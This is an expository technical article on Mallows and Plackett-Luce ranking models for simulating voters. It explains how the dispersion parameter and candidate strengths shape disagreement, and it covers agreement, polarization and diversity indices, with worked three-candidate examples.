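# Mallows and Plackett-Luce models for simulating voters' rankings, and what their parameters say about disagreement

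## Rankings, profiles and simulated voters

Mallows and Plackett-Luce models are probability distributions over the orders in which a voter could rank a list of candidates. A computer can draw any number of simulated voters from them. Researchers in social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, use these voters to test voting rules. They measure how often a voter can gain by misreporting a preference, how often a given candidate wins, or how long a computer takes to find the winner under a rule that is hard to compute. Statisticians also fit the models to rankings that people have given.

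The Mallows model scatters votes around one central ranking, and its dispersion parameter φ sets how widely they scatter. The Plackett-Luce model gives each candidate a positive number called its strength, and stronger candidates tend to rank higher. In both models, the parameters the researcher chooses determine how much the simulated voters disagree and over which candidates.

### Rankings and the distance between them

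A candidate is any of the m options that voters rank, such as a politician, a film or a research proposal. A ranking orders all m candidates from best to worst, without ties. Three candidates a, b and c have six possible rankings: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba, where abc means a first, b second and c last. There are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings of m candidates, or 3,628,800 for ten. A profile is the collection of all n voters' rankings of the same candidates. Many papers call it an election, although it includes neither a voting rule nor a winner.

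*Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) gives an example profile of six voters, in which three rank abc, one ranks bac and two rank cab.

The swap distance between two rankings, also called Kendall's tau distance, is the number of candidate pairs that they order differently. The rankings abc and bac disagree only about a and b, so their distance is 1. The distance between abc and cab is 2 because both put a above b, but they disagree about a and c and about b and c. The distance is also the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one ranking into the other (abc to acb to cab takes two). The rankings bac and cab are reverses of each other, so they disagree on all three pairs. The largest possible distance between two rankings of m candidates is the total number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, which is 3 for three candidates and 45 for ten.

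### Why simulate voters, and what independence assumes

A fair number of real rankings are available, many of them in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, but they often do not suit the experiment. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many real sources cover only three or four candidates and that data relevant to a particular setting are hard to find. Researchers also cannot adjust a real election. To learn whether a voting rule becomes easier to manipulate as voters agree less, they need profiles that differ in agreement and little else, which archives rarely contain. Trying every possible profile is impractical too, since six voters and three candidates already allow 6⁶ = 46,656 profiles, and a hundred voters with ten candidates allow about 10⁶⁵⁶.

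Researchers therefore draw simulated votes from a probability model, called a statistical culture. Most cultures have one or more parameters, so researchers can vary the pattern of the votes while keeping the numbers of candidates and voters fixed.

In both the Mallows and the Plackett-Luce model, voters' rankings are independent draws from the same distribution, so the probability of a whole profile is the product of the probabilities of its rankings. Assuming independence excludes persuasion, party instructions, bandwagons and any other way one person's ranking could change another's.

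The urn model is a culture in which voters' rankings are not independent. It starts with an urn that holds one copy of every ranking, draws one as the first vote, and returns it with extra copies before the next draw. With three candidates and one extra copy, the second voter repeats the first voter's ranking with probability 2/7, compared with 1/6 if rankings were independent and equally likely. Each voter taken alone is still equally likely to hold any of the six rankings, so the dependence shows only when voters are considered together.

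Voters who draw their rankings independently can still agree. If the common distribution puts nearly all its probability on abc, nearly all of them will hold the ranking abc. Because the draws are independent, the share of voters who hold each ranking settles near that ranking's probability in the model as voters are added. The parameters therefore determine the pattern of disagreement almost completely in a large simulated electorate, but chance matters a good deal in a committee of six.

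### Impartial culture

Impartial culture, the simplest statistical culture, has no parameters. Every ranking is equally likely, so each voter holds any given ranking with probability 1/m!. The economist Georges-Théodule Guilbaud used it in 1952 to study the Condorcet paradox, in which one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. With three voters and three candidates, there are 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle arises only when the voters hold abc, bca and cab in some order, or acb, cba and bac in some order. That makes 12 profiles, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%.

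Under this culture, a voter is equally likely to rank either candidate in a pair above the other. Two voters therefore disagree on half of all pairs on average, or 1.5 of the three pairs when there are three candidates. The share of voters who rank a above b averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n voters, which is 5 percentage points with 100 voters and half a point with 10,000.

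### Three fixed points

Against an unfamiliar profile it helps to have a few extreme ones whose meaning is plain. In the identity profile all voters have the same ranking. In the uniformity profile every ranking occurs equally often. In the antagonism profile half the voters have one ranking and the other half have its exact reverse. (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues add a fourth, stratification, in which voters agree on which half of the candidates is better and on nothing else.)

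Uniformity and antagonism are easy to confuse because both split the voters evenly on every pair of candidates. They differ in how disagreement is spread across pairs of voters. With ten candidates, a voter under antagonism agrees completely with half the electorate and disagrees with the rest on all 45 pairs of candidates, while a voter under uniformity disagrees with most others on about half the pairs.

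Impartial culture also differs from uniformity, since it is a method for drawing votes and uniformity is a particular profile. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) describes impartial culture as closely resembling uniformity, which is right for large electorates, but a small sample can only approximate it. If six voters draw their rankings of three candidates by impartial culture, the chance that they produce each of the six rankings exactly once is 6!/6⁶, about 1.5%. The elections in that paper have 8 candidates and 96 voters, so at most 96 of the 40,320 possible rankings can occur.

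### Comparing profiles by position

The swap distance compares two rankings. Comparing two profiles is harder, because the voters in one have no natural partners in the other, and the candidates may be different people altogether. One could search for the matching of voters and candidates that makes the total swap distance smallest, but for more than a few candidates this takes too much computation. Szufa and colleagues use a coarser summary, the frequency matrix, which records the share of voters who put each candidate in each position. For the six voters above (three abc, one bac, two cab) it looks like this:

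| Position | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| third | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Each column describes one candidate, and every row and column sums to 1. The identity profile has a 1 at each candidate's place and zeros elsewhere. The uniformity profile has 1/m in every entry.

The positionwise distance between two profiles measures how much one frequency matrix must change to become the other. Each candidate's column gives the share of voters who rank that candidate in each position. Turning one column into another means moving shares between positions, and each move adds the share moved times the number of positions it travels. The distance is the smallest possible total over all ways of pairing the two profiles' candidates and moving the shares. It therefore doesn't depend on the candidates' names, and the two profiles may have different numbers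 of voters.

To get from the six voters to the identity profile abc, half of a's column moves from second place to first, at a cost of 1/2. For b, 1/6 moves down one place and 1/3 moves up one, which costs another 1/2. For c, 1/3 moves from first place to third, at a cost of 2/3. No other pairing of candidates is cheaper, so the distance is 5/3. The same procedure gives the other distances:

| | Identity | Antagonism | Uniformity |
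|---|---|---|---|
| The six voters | 5/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Identity | 0 | 2 | 8/3 |
| Antagonism | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |

Half of these voters share one ranking, but the profile is still closer to uniformity than to identity, mostly because two voters rank c first while the shared ranking puts it last.

Distances grow with the number of candidates, so Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues divide them by the distance from identity to uniformity, which is (m² − 1)/3 for m candidates. They suspect that no two profiles can be farther apart than this, and they confirmed it by computer for three to seven candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the rescaled distance from antagonism to identity approaches 3/4, and the distance from antagonism to uniformity approaches 1/2.

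Positionwise distance compares only how often candidates stand in each position, so it can miss differences in pairwise majorities. Suppose two voters rank abc, two rank bca and two rank cab. Every candidate stands in every position twice, as when all six rankings occur once each, so the positionwise distance between the two profiles is zero. In the first profile, however, four of the six voters put a above b, four put b above c and four put c above a, which is Condorcet's cycle. In the second, every pair ties three to three. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues define uniformity by the matrix of position frequencies, a looser standard under which the cyclic profile is also uniform. A small positionwise distance is good evidence that candidates' positions are distributed similarly in two profiles, but weaker evidence that a voting rule will treat the profiles alike.

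### How often researchers use each model

*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) surveys papers from three large artificial intelligence conferences, AAAI, IJCAI and AAMAS, from 2010 to 2023 (for IJCAI, from 2009). It found 163 papers with numerical experiments on elections, of which 130 used ranked votes. Of these 130, 62.3% used only synthetic data. Impartial culture appeared in 54.6% and the Mallows model in 28.5%, which made Mallows the second most popular source of synthetic votes. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues have since added the 2024 papers, and the shares barely changed, to 55% and 30% of 140 papers.

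Impartial culture is the most used model, but that doesn't mean researchers believe in it. The survey calls it highly unrealistic and describes it as a bit worrisome that 16.2% of the papers used nothing else. The survey still accepts it as a common yardstick because it has no parameters, so it is the same distribution in every experiment.

The survey gives Plackett-Luce neither a heading nor a percentage. Its appendix, which lists the data behind each of the 130 papers, names the model for at least five (about 4%), three of them from 2023. It describes how the candidates' strengths were set in three cases, each different. Kruger and Schneckenburger, who studied the scoring of Olympic sport climbing, made each candidate twice as strong as the one before. Terzopoulou derived the strengths from a normal distribution and varied its spread. Nguyen and Zhang, testing a method for fitting Plackett-Luce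 mixtures rather than a voting rule, drew strengths at random for five candidates and set all the others to 1.

There is no firmer convention for choosing the Mallows dispersion parameter φ. Some papers use a grid of values (0.1, 0.2 and so on), and others use a single value, such as 0.5 or 0.8. Szufa and colleagues remark that many papers seem to choose their data sources by intuition or by copying earlier work. A paper that reports φ = 0.8 tells readers exactly how the votes were drawn, but it is not obvious from the number alone how closely the voters agree, whether they disagree about the leading candidates or only about the weakest ones, or whether they could ever form two opposing camps.

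## Ways to measure disagreement in a profile

To express φ = 0.8 as an amount of disagreement, we need a measure that works on any profile, whichever model produced it. Most such measures start by comparing candidates in pairs. The pair share of a over b, written p, is the fraction of voters who rank a above b, and the remaining 1 − p rank b above a. Among the six voters from the previous section (three abc, one bac, two cab), five put a above b, four put a above c and four put b above c, so the pair shares are 5/6, 2/3 and 2/3.

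Now pick two voters at random, independently of each other. They disagree about a and b if the first prefers a and the second b, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The chance of disagreement is therefore 2p(1 − p). It is 0 when voters are unanimous and reaches its maximum, 1/2, when they split evenly. For the six voters the three chances are 5/18, 4/9 and 4/9. Their sum, 7/6, is the expected swap distance between the two voters, out of a possible 3. (This allows picking the same voter twice. For two different voters, multiply by n/(n − 1), which gives 1.4.)

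The agreement index instead averages the gap between the two sides over all pairs. The gap on one pair is |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|. For the six voters, the gaps are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the index is 4/9. A unanimous profile scores 1, and a profile that splits evenly on every pair scores 0.

On a single pair, the gap g and the chance of disagreement determine each other, since 2p(1 − p) = (1 − g²)/2. But two profiles with the same average gap can have different average chances of disagreement. If half the voters rank abcd and half cbad, everyone puts d last and the other three pairs tie, so the index is 1/2. If three quarters rank abcd and one quarter the reverse, every gap is 1/2 and the index is again 1/2. Two random voters disagree on an average of 1.5 of the six pairs in the first profile and 2.25 in the second.

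Small profiles also tend to show more agreement than the distribution they are drawn from. Under impartial culture the true gap on every pair is 0, but by chance the index averages 0.31 for six voters and about 0.08 for a hundred. The 4/9 above is therefore not far above the average for six random rankings.

### Disagreement, diversity or polarization?

One minus the index equals the average over pairs of 2·min(p, 1 − p), or twice the minority's share. The index is 0 for both uniformity and antagonism, since voters split evenly on every pair in both cases. Researchers have nevertheless read 1 minus the index as a measure of several different things.

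*Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group* (Hashemi and Endriss, 2014) treats disagreement as diversity and proposes three families of diversity index. The simplest counts the distinct rankings in a profile. Another adds up the distances between all pairs of voters. With swap distance, this is another form of 2p(1 − p), and the total for the six voters is 21. The third adds up the voters' distances from a compromise, such as the majority relation, which orders each pair of candidates as most voters do. With the majority relation, each voter adds 1 for every pair on which they are in the minority, so the total is the number of minority opinions, 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 for the six voters. Subtracting the agreement index from 1 gives 5/9, and multiplying that by n × m(m − 1)/4 = 9 gives the same total. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz had already studied this kind of measure, as the similarity of a group's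 preferences, in *Measuring the cohesiveness of preferences* (2013).

The summed swap distances are useful whatever they are called. Hashemi and Endriss drew a million impartial-culture profiles with 5 candidates and 50 voters. In profiles with larger sums, Condorcet cycles were more frequent, different voting rules picked the same winner less often, and the average voter ranked fewer candidates below the Borda winner.

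Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2015), in *Measuring polarization in preferences*, take the same quantity as polarization, adding up antagonisms over pairs of candidates. Their starting point, which they restate in *Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences* (2017), is a choice between two candidates. There a society is least polarized when everyone agrees and most polarized when it splits in half. With more candidates they apply this to each pair. The later paper also proves that two conditions suffice to force a measure of this type. The first is that unanimity scores 0 and two equal camps with opposite rankings score 1. The second concerns merging two electorates whose majorities never conflict on any pair: the polarization of the whole must be the average of the two, weighted by size. The only measures that meet both are weighted sums of minority shares over pairs, and equal weights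 give 1 minus the agreement index. (The formula printed for the equal-weight case gives half that value, which contradicts the first condition.)

On this view, polarization is a property of each pair separately, so it doesn't matter whether the voters who rank a above b are the same people who rank c above d. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues reject this in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*. They argue that 1 minus the index measures only disagreement, not diversity or polarization, because it is highest both when voters form two hostile camps and when their opinions are completely spread out. They also cite Levin, Milner and Perrings, who wrote in 2021 that extreme polarization brings a loss of diversity. If so, no single number can measure both.

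Can and his co-authors define polarization consistently, and their theorem holds. But applied to a whole electorate, their measure rates impartial culture, which has no camps, as polarized as an electorate can be. This is not a problem when studying a single yes-or-no issue. For simulated voters, where the question is often whether camps exist, "disagreement" is a safer word than "polarization".

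### Kemeny distances and what they add

One way to detect camps is to measure how well a few rankings represent the voters. For a single ranking, one measure is its Kemeny score, the sum of its swap distances to all the votes. A Kemeny ranking is one with the smallest score. For the six voters, abc scores 5, acb scores 7, bac and cab score 9, bca scores 11 and cba scores 13, so abc is the Kemeny ranking.

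When majorities do not form a cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows the majority on every pair, and the agreement index is 1 − 2 × (lowest Kemeny score)/(n × number of pairs). Here that is 1 − 10/18 = 4/9 again. The formula does not hold when there is a cycle, because no ranking can follow all the majorities at once.

The k-Kemeny distance is the smallest total distance between the voters and any set of k rankings, where each voter's distance is measured to the nearest ranking in the set. For the six voters, the distance is 1 when k = 2, using abc and cab, because the only bac voter is one swap from abc. Adding bac as a third ranking reduces the distance to 0.

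Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues build two indices from these distances. The polarization index is the drop from the 1-Kemeny to the 2-Kemeny distance, divided by n × m(m − 1)/4, the largest possible 1-Kemeny distance. Two equal camps with opposite rankings score 1, because their 1-Kemeny distance is at its maximum and their 2-Kemeny distance is zero. Unequal camps score lower, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.2. The diversity index divides each k-Kemeny distance by k, adds the results for every k from 1 to n, and divides the total by n × m(m − 1)/2. It is high when the distances stay large even with many representative rankings.

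Hashemi and Endriss (2015), in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences*, a talk, put the last three profiles in this table side by side and asked which is the most diverse:

| Six voters | Agreement index | 1-, 2- and 3-Kemeny distances | Polarization index | Diversity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three abc, one bac, two cab | 0.44 | 5, 1, 0 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| two each of abc, bca, cab | 0.33 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
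| three abc, three cba | 0 | 9, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| one of each ranking | 0 | 9, 4, 3 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The new indices separate the two profiles that tie on agreement. But the uniform profile, in the bottom row, still has a polarization of 0.56, which seems too high for a profile without camps. This happens because there are only three candidates, so every ranking is within one swap of either a given ranking or its reverse, and two representatives fit even a uniform profile well.

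The polarization index of uniformity is 0.232 with 8 candidates and falls to 0.13, 0.054 and 0.024 with 20, 100 and 500. Suppose the two representatives are any ranking and its reverse. With m candidates there are N = m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a voter who disagrees with the first ranking on d pairs disagrees with the second on N − d. The distance to the nearer one is therefore less than N/2 by the difference between d and N/2. For random rankings, d has mean N/2 and standard deviation √(m(m − 1)(2m + 5)/72), and its average deviation from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. With 8 candidates, N/2 is 14 and the standard deviation is 4.04, so the second ranking saves about 3.2 of 14 swaps, or 23%. The same calculation gives the values for the larger sizes. As candidates are added, the standard deviation shrinks relative to N/2, so a second representative reduces the distance by a smaller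 proportion.

The diversity index has a less convenient scale. Antagonism always scores 1/2, not 0, because the sum includes the 1-Kemeny distance. Uniformity scores higher the more candidates there are, and an electorate with far fewer than m! voters scores well below uniformity, however varied its votes. Diversity values are therefore comparable only between profiles with the same numbers of candidates and voters. Dividing by k is a technical convenience, and later work by some of the same researchers has used other weights.

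The method does not depend on rankings. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) apply it to ballots on which voters only approve or disapprove of each candidate, in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*. They sort voters into like-minded groups, call the profile diverse if agreement within the groups stays low, and measure polarization by how much agreement rises when the electorate is split into two groups.

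### Computing the indices, and a test on 292 elections

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with only four voters, which means no one knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. It is easy when the profile is single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be placed on a left-right line so that each voter's favourites, however many one counts, form an unbroken stretch of it. Majorities then do not cycle. But Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025) prove in *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* that finding the best two rankings to represent the voters (k = 2) is NP-hard even for single-peaked profiles. They give a fast method for single-crossing profiles, in which the voters can be lined up so that opinion on each pair of candidates changes sides at most once along the line.

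In practice researchers approximate, first by choosing representatives only from the rankings that voters actually hold. This at most doubles the distance. If each ideal representative is replaced by the vote closest to it, then for any voter at distance d from the representative, the replacement is also at most d from the representative, and so at most 2d from the voter. The remaining task is a standard problem of placing k facilities so that customers travel as little as possible. For their experiments, Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues used local search, which starts with k votes and exchanges one at a time for as long as the total falls. They also ran a version that started from a greedy choice, and kept the smaller result.

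This local search guarantees only that its answer is at most ten times the true distance. Typical errors are probably far smaller, but nobody has measured them against exact values for these profiles. The polarization index is a difference between two such estimates, so an error can make it too high or too low.

Their test covered 292 elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters each. The Mallows model and the urn model generated 48 elections each, and others came from impartial culture, single-peaked models and models that represent voters and candidates as points in space. Another 24 used votes sampled from an Irish election, a survey about sushi and a French voting experiment. For each election they computed the three indices and the total swap distance to identity, antagonism and an approximation of uniformity, using the matching of voters and candidates that made each distance smallest.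 Each index had a correlation below −0.9 with the distance from its own reference profile, so elections with a higher agreement index tended to be closer to identity, and likewise for the other two. Mallows profiles ranged from identity towards impartial culture, and urn profiles with strong copying lay between identity and antagonism.

This is good evidence that the indices order profiles sensibly, though part of the correlation follows from how the indices and the test were designed. The indices and the distances are both based on swap distance, and the researchers designed the polarization and diversity indices to score high on the same profiles they then used to check them. Another 22 of the elections were blends of antagonism with identity or with near-uniformity, so they lie along the expected lines by construction. The researchers did not repeat the test with other numbers of candidates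 because they could not carry out the computation.

### Disagreement about one candidate

Voters can agree about most candidates and disagree about one, so some measures apply to a single candidate. One is rank variance, the average squared difference between the candidate's position in each vote and its mean position. Among the six voters, a is first three times and second three times, so its mean position is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25. Candidate c is first twice and last four times, with mean 7/3 and variance 8/9, so the voters disagree more about c than about a.

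Divisiveness, a measure by Navarrete and colleagues, compares how two groups of voters rank a candidate c. For each rival b, one group ranks c above b and the other ranks b above c. The divisiveness of c is the difference between its average positions in the two groups, averaged over all rivals. Among the six voters, the two who rank c above b put c first and the other four put c last, a difference of 2. Splitting the voters by whether they prefer c to a gives the same groups, so the divisiveness of c is 2, the maximum with three candidates. The divisiveness of a is 0.675.

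Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, compare these measures on four profiles with 15 candidates. Voters place a as the table describes and order the other 14 at random:

| Position of a | Agreement index | Rank variance of a | Divisiveness of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| every position equally likely | 0 | 18.67 | 5.33 |
| first for half, last for half | 0 | 49 | 14 |
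| first for 5%, last for 95% | 0.12 | 9.31 | 14 |
| first for 4/21, last for 4/21, eighth for the rest | 0 | 18.67 | 5.33 |

They call the second profile antagonism, but it differs from the half-and-reverse profile because its voters divide over a and have no systematic disagreement about the other candidates. Rank variance is highest there, at 7² = 49, since every voter puts a seven places from the middle. Divisiveness is just as high in the third profile, where only one voter in twenty ranks a first, because the two groups rank a 14 places apart and divisiveness depends on that gap regardless of the groups' sizes. Whether this is useful depends on the purpose. A researcher might want to find a small group of strong supporters, but the group might also be noise from a few voters who filled in the ballot upside down.

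The agreement index in the third profile is 0.12 only because it averages the 14 pairs that include a, each with a gap of 0.9, with the 91 evenly split pairs among the other candidates.

### Pairs, triples and larger sets

The first two profiles in the table have the same pair shares, all 1/2, but very different rank variances, so rank variance cannot be computed from pair shares alone. To find what else is needed, Ouaguenouni and colleagues record, for every set of candidates, the share of voters who rank each member first within that set. Sets of two give the pair shares, and sets of three give, for example, the share who prefer a to both b and c. The level of a measure is the size of the largest set it needs. The agreement index has level 2, while rank variance and divisiveness have level 3.

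The variance of a candidate's rank depends on triples of candidates as well as pairs. A candidate's rank depends on how many rivals it beats, which is a sum of yes-or-no events, one for each rival. The variance of that sum is the sum of the separate variances, p(1 − p) each, where p is the share of voters who rank the candidate above that rival, plus twice the covariance of every two events. For candidate a and rivals b and c, the covariance depends on the share of voters who rank a above both. With three candidates and all pairs tied, the separate variances add up to 1/2. If a third of voters rank a first, as when all rankings are equally common, the covariance term adds 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) and the variance is 2/3. If half rank a first and half rank it last, the term adds 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) and the variance is 1.

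Averaging rank variance over all the candidates removes its advantage over pair shares. Each voter uses the positions 1 to m once, so the sum of their squares is the same for every voter. The total variance therefore depends only on the candidates' mean positions, which can be calculated from pair shares. With three candidates, the variances are 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3 if all rankings are equally common, and 1, 0 and 1 if half the voters hold one ranking and half hold its reverse. Both average 2/3, so the camps show up only in the differences between the candidates' variances.

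Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that for every k there are two profiles that match on all sets of up to k candidates but differ on sets of k + 1. In one of their examples, with k = 3 and five candidates, candidate a is equally likely to take each of the five positions in the first profile, and takes them with probabilities 3/20, 7/20, 1/20, 5/20 and 4/20 in the second. The other candidates are in random order. In both profiles, a beats any one rival half the time and any two rivals a third of the time, but a beats any three rivals with probability 1/4 in the first and 19/80 in the second. The first and last rows of the table above match on sets of up to four candidates and differ only on larger sets. Under the Plackett-Luce model, or with single-peaked preferences on a known axis, the pair shares determine the shares for all larger sets.

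The polarization and diversity indices fall outside this scheme because the k-Kemeny distances for k of 2 or more depend on whole rankings. For example, in one profile two voters rank abcd and two rank badc, and in another the four voters rank abcd, badc, abdc and bacd. In every set of candidates, each member comes first equally often in the two profiles, so no measure at any level of the scheme can distinguish them. But two representative rankings match every voter in the first profile and leave a total distance of 2 in the second, which gives polarization indices of 1/3 and 1/6. In the first profile, a voter's order of a and b determines their order of c and d, while in the second the two orders are independent.

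## The Mallows model and its dispersion parameter

In 1957 the statistician Colin Mallows described a family of models that turn distances between rankings into probabilities. The best-known member uses the swap distance. It has two parameters, a central ranking and a dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1. A voter holds a given ranking with probability

φᵈ / Z,

where d is the ranking's swap distance from the central ranking and Z is the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional pair that a vote orders against the central ranking multiplies its probability by φ. At φ = 0.5, a ranking three swaps from the centre is one eighth as likely as the centre itself. At φ = 1 distance makes no difference, which is impartial culture. As φ approaches 0, nearly every voter holds the central ranking.

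Z is the sum of φᵈ over all m! rankings, and this sum factors neatly:

Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φᵐ⁻¹)

For ten candidates, nine brackets replace 3,628,800 terms. Z is the same for every central ranking.

Statisticians usually write e^(−θd) instead of φᵈ, with φ = e^(−θ), so φ = 0.5 corresponds to θ = 0.693. A larger θ means less spread, although Tang (2018), in *Mallows Ranking Models*, also calls θ the dispersion parameter. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses φ for the exponent θ, so φ = 0.5 in that paper corresponds to φ = e^(−0.5) = 0.607 here. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, divide the exponent by the number of candidates. Parameter values from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking each paper's formula.

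### Three candidates with φ = 0.5

Let the central ranking be abc. Then Z = 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, and the six probabilities are:

| Ranking | Swap distance | φᵈ | Probability | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 1 | 0.381 | 8/21 |
| acb | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 | 4/21 |
| bac | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 | 4/21 |
| bca | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 2/21 |
| cab | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 2/21 |
| cba | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 1/21 |

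The expected distance from the central ranking is (4 + 4 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1)/21 = 19/21, or 0.905, compared with 1.5 under impartial culture. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) gives a general formula, credited to Diaconis and Ram, in which the expected distance is mφ/(1 − φ) minus the sum of iφⁱ/(1 − φⁱ) for i from 1 to m. Here the first term is 3 and the sum is 1 + 0.667 + 0.429 = 2.095, which again gives 0.905.

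Candidate a comes first with probability 12/21 = 4/7, b with 2/7 and c with 1/7. With any number of candidates, each one's share of first places is φ times the share of the candidate just above it in the central ranking. (A Plackett-Luce model with strengths 4, 2 and 1 has the same first places.)

The central ranking is always the most common vote, but it can still be rare. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, Z is 296, so about one voter in 300 has that ranking.

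### Drawing votes by repeated insertion

Mallows explained the model as a process of comparing pairs. *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) traces the idea back to Condorcet, who in 1785 described voters as fallible judges of a correct order. A voter compares every pair of candidates separately and reverses the central ranking's order for each pair with probability p, which is below 1/2. If the results form a ranking, that ranking is the vote, and if they contain a cycle, the voter starts again. The resulting votes follow the Mallows formula with φ = p/(1 − p), so φ = 0.5 corresponds to p = 1/3.

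This is an inefficient way to draw votes on a computer when there are many candidates. At φ = 0.5, the pairwise answers form a cycle two times in nine with three candidates, but with ten candidates only about one attempt in 284,000 produces a ranking.

Researchers use repeated insertion instead, a method that Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter published in 2004. It takes the candidates in their central order and inserts them one by one into a growing list. For the example, the steps are:

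1. Put a on the list.
2. Insert b below a with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3, or above a with probability 0.5/1.5 = 1/3.
3. Insert c at the bottom with probability 1/1.75 = 4/7, in the middle with probability 0.5/1.75 = 2/7, or at the top with probability 0.25/1.75 = 1/7.

To produce bca, b must go above a, and then c must go between them, which has probability 1/3 × 2/7 = 2/21, as in the table. In general, the i-th candidate goes into position j of the i available with probability φⁱ⁻ʲ/(1 + φ + … + φⁱ⁻¹).

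The method is exact because inserting the ith candidate at position j puts it ahead of i − j candidates that the central ranking places above it. This adds i − j disagreements, which later insertions cannot undo. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps therefore gives φᵈ in the numerator and Z in the denominator.

The time needed to sample a ranking grows only with the square of the number of candidates, which is why recent work such as *MenuNet* (2026), on matching markets, still draws its preferences this way. Anyone who writes a sampler can check it against the formula. *Mallows' Models*, from the documentation of prefsampling, a software library for simulating votes, plots the observed frequency of each ranking against its exact probability for φ = 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

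Because the insertions are independent, the distance is a sum of independent terms, one for each candidate inserted. In the example, b adds 1/3 on average and c adds 4/7, so the average distance is again 19/21.

### Which pairs voters disagree about

If two candidates are adjacent in the central ranking, a vote puts them in the same order with probability 1/(1 + φ), or 2/3 in the example. Exchanging the two in any ranking, with the other candidates left where they are, changes its swap distance from the central ranking by exactly 1, because no candidate stands between them there. The rankings therefore form pairs, and in each pair the one with the two candidates in reverse order is φ times as likely as the other.

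This argument doesn't depend on where the neighbours stand. Voters reverse the best two candidates exactly as often as the worst two.

Candidates farther apart are harder to reverse. A vote cannot put c above a without also putting b above a or c above b, so reversing a and c takes at least two swaps. For candidates k places apart in the central ranking it takes at least k. The probability that a vote keeps them in order is

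(k + 1)/(1 − φᵏ⁺¹) − k/(1 − φᵏ).

For a and c in the example, k = 2 and the formula gives 3/0.875 − 2/0.75 = 0.762. This matches the table, where abc, acb and bac together have probability 16/21. The number of candidates does not appear in the formula because later insertions leave the order of earlier candidates unchanged.

| Places apart | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
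| 2 | 0.941 | 0.762 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.838 | 0.628 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.934 | 0.695 |
| 9 | over 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.808 |

Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, warns against confusing the probability of an error in a single comparison with its probability in the finished ranking. In Mallows's process with p = 1/3, a judge who compares only a and c puts them in the wrong order a third of the time. In the finished ranking the error rate is 5/21, or 24%, because many of the errors create a cycle and the judge discards them. For neighbours the two probabilities are equal.

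Most disagreement in a Mallows profile is between candidates of similar standing. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, a vote differs from the central ranking on an average of 7.27 of the 45 pairs. The nine pairs that are neighbours in the central ranking, a fifth of all pairs, account for 3 of those 7.27 disagreements, and pairs at most three places apart account for 83%. Raising φ makes disagreement more frequent throughout the ranking and more common between candidates who are far apart, but it cannot confine disagreement to the top or to a few controversial candidates.

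### One cluster, never two camps

Any vote other than the central ranking has two adjacent candidates in the wrong order. Swapping them reduces the distance by 1 and gives a ranking that is 1/φ times as likely. Repeating this always ends at the central ranking, so the distribution has a single peak for every φ below 1. The normal distribution also has a single peak, and some researchers call the Mallows model the normal distribution of rankings.

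A single Mallows model cannot produce two camps, because raising φ loosens its one cluster until, at φ = 1, no cluster remains. A researcher who wants to simulate camps needs a mixture of Mallows models with different central rankings.

Each pair probability exceeds 1/2, so as voters are added, majorities come to agree with the central ranking on every pair and Condorcet cycles disappear. The agreement index in the example therefore approaches 1 − 2 × 0.905/3 = 0.40, by the earlier formula for profiles without a cycle. The part subtracted from 1 is the normalised dispersion, norm-φ.

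### Fitting the model to votes

The usual way to estimate the parameters is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the central ranking and φ that make the observed votes most probable. The probability of n independent votes is φᴰ/Zⁿ, where D is the sum of their swap distances from the central ranking. Since φ is below 1 and Z doesn't depend on the central ranking, the best central ranking for any φ is the one with the smallest D, called the Kemeny ranking.

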